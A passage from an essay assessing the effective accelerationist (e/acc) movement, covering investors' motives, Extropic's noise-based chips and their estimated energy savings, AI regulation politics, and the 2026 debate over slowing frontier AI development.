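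Asparouhova borrows a distinction from the investor Peter Thiel. A definite optimist has a plan for improving the future and works on it, while an indefinite optimist expects things to improve without knowing how. She associates e/acc with the definite kind, and many of the engineers who liked it may well fit. But her most convincing examples are organisations outside the movement, such as Frontier, a billion-dollar fund for removing carbon from the air, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on how governments fund research. She acknowledges that some of these efforts have nothing to do with e/acc.

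But the movement's theory also fits Thiel's definition of indefinite optimism almost exactly. Verdon and bayeslord argue that nobody can foresee or steer what markets and evolution will produce, and that the results will be good. An anonymous e/acc post quoted by Asparouhova tells readers to build something hard and promises that "Existence will take care of the rest."

Pessimism can do damage, and people can usefully argue against it without a complete philosophy. If e/acc persuaded a few hundred engineers to leave dull jobs and work on reactors or vaccines, it did some good even if everything it said about entropy was wrong. Mood is a poor guide to AGI, though, because people can misjudge a danger when they are cheerful as easily as when they are frightened.

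### Who makes money from acceleration

Andreessen has an obvious financial interest in how AI is regulated, since strict rules could make many of his firm's holdings worth less. Two months after he published the manifesto, the firm led a €385 million investment in the French AI company Mistral, and in January 2026 it announced that it had raised $15 billion in new funds.

He has also been franker than most investors about what employers stand to gain. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that in May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a bot redoes its work without complaint, is never ill and "never files HR complaints". A month earlier he had called stories about AI destroying jobs "all fake" and predicted a massive jobs boom. Both claims could be true, since machines have often replaced one kind of worker and created work for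 another. But he also told Rogan that programmers who use AI are working longer hours than ever, and most people would not expect that from the abundance he promised in the manifesto.

White asks where to find billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then concluded that their own fortunes were indefensible. This is a good test of whether people will accept an argument that goes against their interests. Effective altruists do a little better, as White partly concedes, since some live modestly and give away much of what they earn, whereas a rich investor can follow e/acc just by continuing to invest.

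Failing this test doesn't make anyone's argument false. A motive is a good reason to distrust claims that people can't check, but a bad reason to reject an argument whose premises are public. With the same inputs, the break-even comparison of lives lost to delay and lives saved by caution gives the same result whoever does the arithmetic. Andreessen's motive should affect how far people trust the numbers he puts into it, such as how many lives AI will save each year.

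### What Extropic has built

Verdon's interest lies in his company, Extropic, and the claims it makes for its chips are the kind that outsiders should check. An ordinary processor uses a good deal of energy to calculate random-looking numbers, which some AI models need in huge quantities. Extropic's circuits get randomness from the natural electrical noise in transistors. In a simple version of the design, each cell on the chip is either 0 or 1, and its neighbours influence which it will be:

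P(cell = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + sum of w × neighbour's value)))

Here b is the cell's own bias towards 1, and each w is the strength of its connection to one neighbour. If the terms inside the inner brackets add up to 0, the cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they add up to 2, it will be 1 about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts b and w. The chip then updates its cells repeatedly until they settle into a pattern that resembles the training data, such as a picture of a shoe.

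Extropic's *Summer 2026 Announcement* (2026) describes a chip the company has built, called X0, and a desktop machine built around it, the XTR-0. The company has sent the XTR-0 to early users so they can experiment with this kind of computing.

The famous figure for energy savings is an estimate, not a measurement of that machine. In October 2025 the company's researchers, including Verdon, estimated that their design could match a graphics processor on a simple image test with about 10,000 times less energy. They had made and measured the circuit that produces random bits, but they modelled the energy use of a complete chip. The test used a version of Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothes, in which each picture has 784 pixels that are either black or white. A current image generator typically produces about a million pixels in full colour. In the summer announcement,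 Extropic says its papers on generative models and drug discovery show gains of several orders of magnitude for a "Z1-like chip", so these are also calculations about a design.

Even a specialist paper on this kind of computing, *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026), mistakenly credits Extropic with having manufactured hardware that achieved the 10,000-fold gain. It also identifies a serious obstacle to using such chips for larger models. Each cell connects only to nearby cells, but large models need distant parts to influence one another. Connecting every pair among 10,000 features would take about 50 million wires. The paper proposes a workaround, but the energy savings it reports are also theoretical.

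Extropic's approach is legitimate research, and early results on small problems are normal for a new kind of chip. Those results don't yet show that the chip will make useful AI cheaper. The American government thinks the work is worth the financial risk. In July 2026, Extropic announced a letter of intent with the Department of Commerce for up to $75 million to develop its chips and manufacture them in the United States (Extropic, 2026). A letter of intent comes before a grant, so the money had not yet been awarded.

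The letter is a little awkward for a founder who has argued that officials understand too little about the economy to steer it, because a government that chooses which new chips to fund is steering the economy. A sympathetic reader could say he would be foolish to refuse money his competitors would take. The letter also complicates the idea that he opposes government simply because it costs him money. Some rules might even help Extropic, since limits on the electricity that data centres could use would make chips that need far less of it more valuable.

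### Politics with and without the label

Supporters and opponents of e/acc both tend to credit it with America's turn against AI regulation. Some connections are easy to trace. Andreessen advised Donald Trump's team after the 2024 election, and Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen's firm, became a senior White House adviser on AI. Jim O'Neill, whom Asparouhova had listed as taking an interest in e/acc, became deputy secretary of health in 2025.

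But O'Neill had argued in 2014, eight years before e/acc appeared, that the Food and Drug Administration should approve drugs once companies had shown they were safe, and let proof that they worked come later. Much of the movement's programme is also older than the movement. American conservatives have opposed regulation for generations, and technology investors already disliked it before Beff Jezos argued against it. The label helped people with these views recognise one another, and perhaps made the views seem new.

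The administration's reasons also differ from the movement's. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that when Trump rejected a significant slowdown in September 2026, he said the United States must not give up its lead over China. A nationalist who wants America to win a race and a post-humanist who wants intelligence to fill the galaxy can support the same policy this year, but they would disagree if China agreed to stop.

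One part of e/acc's outlook, its hostility to effective altruism, does seem to have reached Washington. According to The New Republic, the Department of Defense set off a feud in 2026 by posting "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The founders of e/acc had chosen the same target four years earlier. The department didn't necessarily get the idea from them, since by 2026 effective altruists were closely involved in arguments over AI safety policy, and the fraud of their best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had made them easy to attack.

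In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates from either party who favoured light national rules over stricter state ones. This was far more than the e/acc founders could have raised, and the donors didn't need to share their philosophy. OpenAI says it would welcome federal safety requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want more safeguards.

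Investors' money has probably helped to weaken some rules and discourage others, but it hasn't stopped them all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. Leading the Future named a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as its first target, but a month later the governor signed a softened version of the act.

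The movement's style may even have worked against it. In March 2023 the musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, told the founders on Twitter that they were "freaking people out" and giving non-profits a reason to agitate for regulation. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted by Fortune, described the attitude behind Andreessen's manifesto as "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because contempt for the rest of society turns people against growth. A movement that wants the public to accept rapid change has little to gain from insulting people who are nervous about it. Nobody has measured the effect, though, and it was probably small, since Americans had plenty of other reasons to worry about AI.

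### The call to slow down

Until 2026, the movement's main opponents were outside the companies that build AI, or at least not among their leaders. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and argued that development was already moving too fast for researchers to keep it safe.

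The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported much of his plan. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. E/acc would most need the support of these people because they run the companies that would do the accelerating.

The most prominent opponent was David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI adviser until March. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In September he told the laboratories that if they thought superintelligence was too dangerous, they could simply agree not to build it, and should not demand their preferred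 regulations in return. That is a fair challenge to a company that keeps building, but it is less convincing as a solution, because a laboratory that stops alone may fall behind its rivals, and laboratories that agree to stop together may break competition law. Amodei had asked for an exemption from that law, although Altman thought the companies could start without one.

Hardly any of this opposition came from e/acc. The Indian Express quotes none of its founders, nor Andreessen or Garry Tan. A newspaper's choice of quotations is weak evidence, but the objections in the article are not distinctive to e/acc either. Sacks objected to special treatment for particular companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said a few laboratories couldn't solve safety behind closed doors.

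Verdon had already answered proposals like Amodei's in the Manifold interview, released in July. He and Hsu discussed a pause at length, and he objected that a slowdown would put control of AI in very few hands. This part of his case has held up best, and Delangue, Gomez and Nadella now share the fear without relying on his thermodynamic argument. Amodei's plan partly addresses it by letting outside evaluators see what the laboratories are doing, but the evaluators would not stop a small group of companies from deciding how fast everyone else may go.

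The dispute also produced many accusations about motives, most of them aimed at those who wanted to slow down. Sacks told them to stop pretending they were "purely altruistic". The investor Michael Burry said that established companies wanted to hold back competitors and that talk of danger was useful "hype & puffery" before they went public. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, had suggested a few days earlier that the laboratories were stirring up fear to sell security products. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspected a different commercial reason, that a race costing billions is not the best sales pitch.

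These suspicions may be partly correct, but White says the same about accelerationists. If having money at stake were enough to refute an argument, Amodei's case for slowing down and Andreessen's case for speeding up would both be false, along with the objections of Huang and Sacks. Some claims do depend on trust, such as a laboratory's report that a model it hasn't released is dangerous. Outsiders can't easily check such a report, so they have good reason to ask what the laboratory gains by making it. Independent evaluators would help, and accelerationists who suspect the laboratories of exaggerating should especially want them.

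### The argument without the movement

The argument that over-regulation forfeits benefits, such as treatments that patients are waiting for, has never depended on e/acc. Sam Peltzman made it about drugs in 1973, and Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, worked out the most careful version for AI. Accelerationists and effective altruists are also not clearly divided. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, appears with Verdon in Longview's *The Accelerationists*, a podcast episode about people who want AI to arrive sooner, yet The New Republic reports that he has described his charitable giving in terms close to effective altruism.

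The parties, the insults and the investments don't affect most of the argument, but they do affect the premise that people will notice when AI becomes dangerous and stop in time. Zack Korman's hope that society will learn from smaller failures relies on this premise, and so does Bostrom's plan to build AGI quickly and then pause for testing. Whether it is true depends partly on how influential people respond to bad news. When accelerationists dismiss everyone who reports a danger as a doomer, or accuse a critic of violence for describing how laws work, they make it less likely that anyone will act on a warning. They could strengthen their case by answering the question Leahy put to Verdon in 2024 and saying which test results or accidents would persuade them to slow down.
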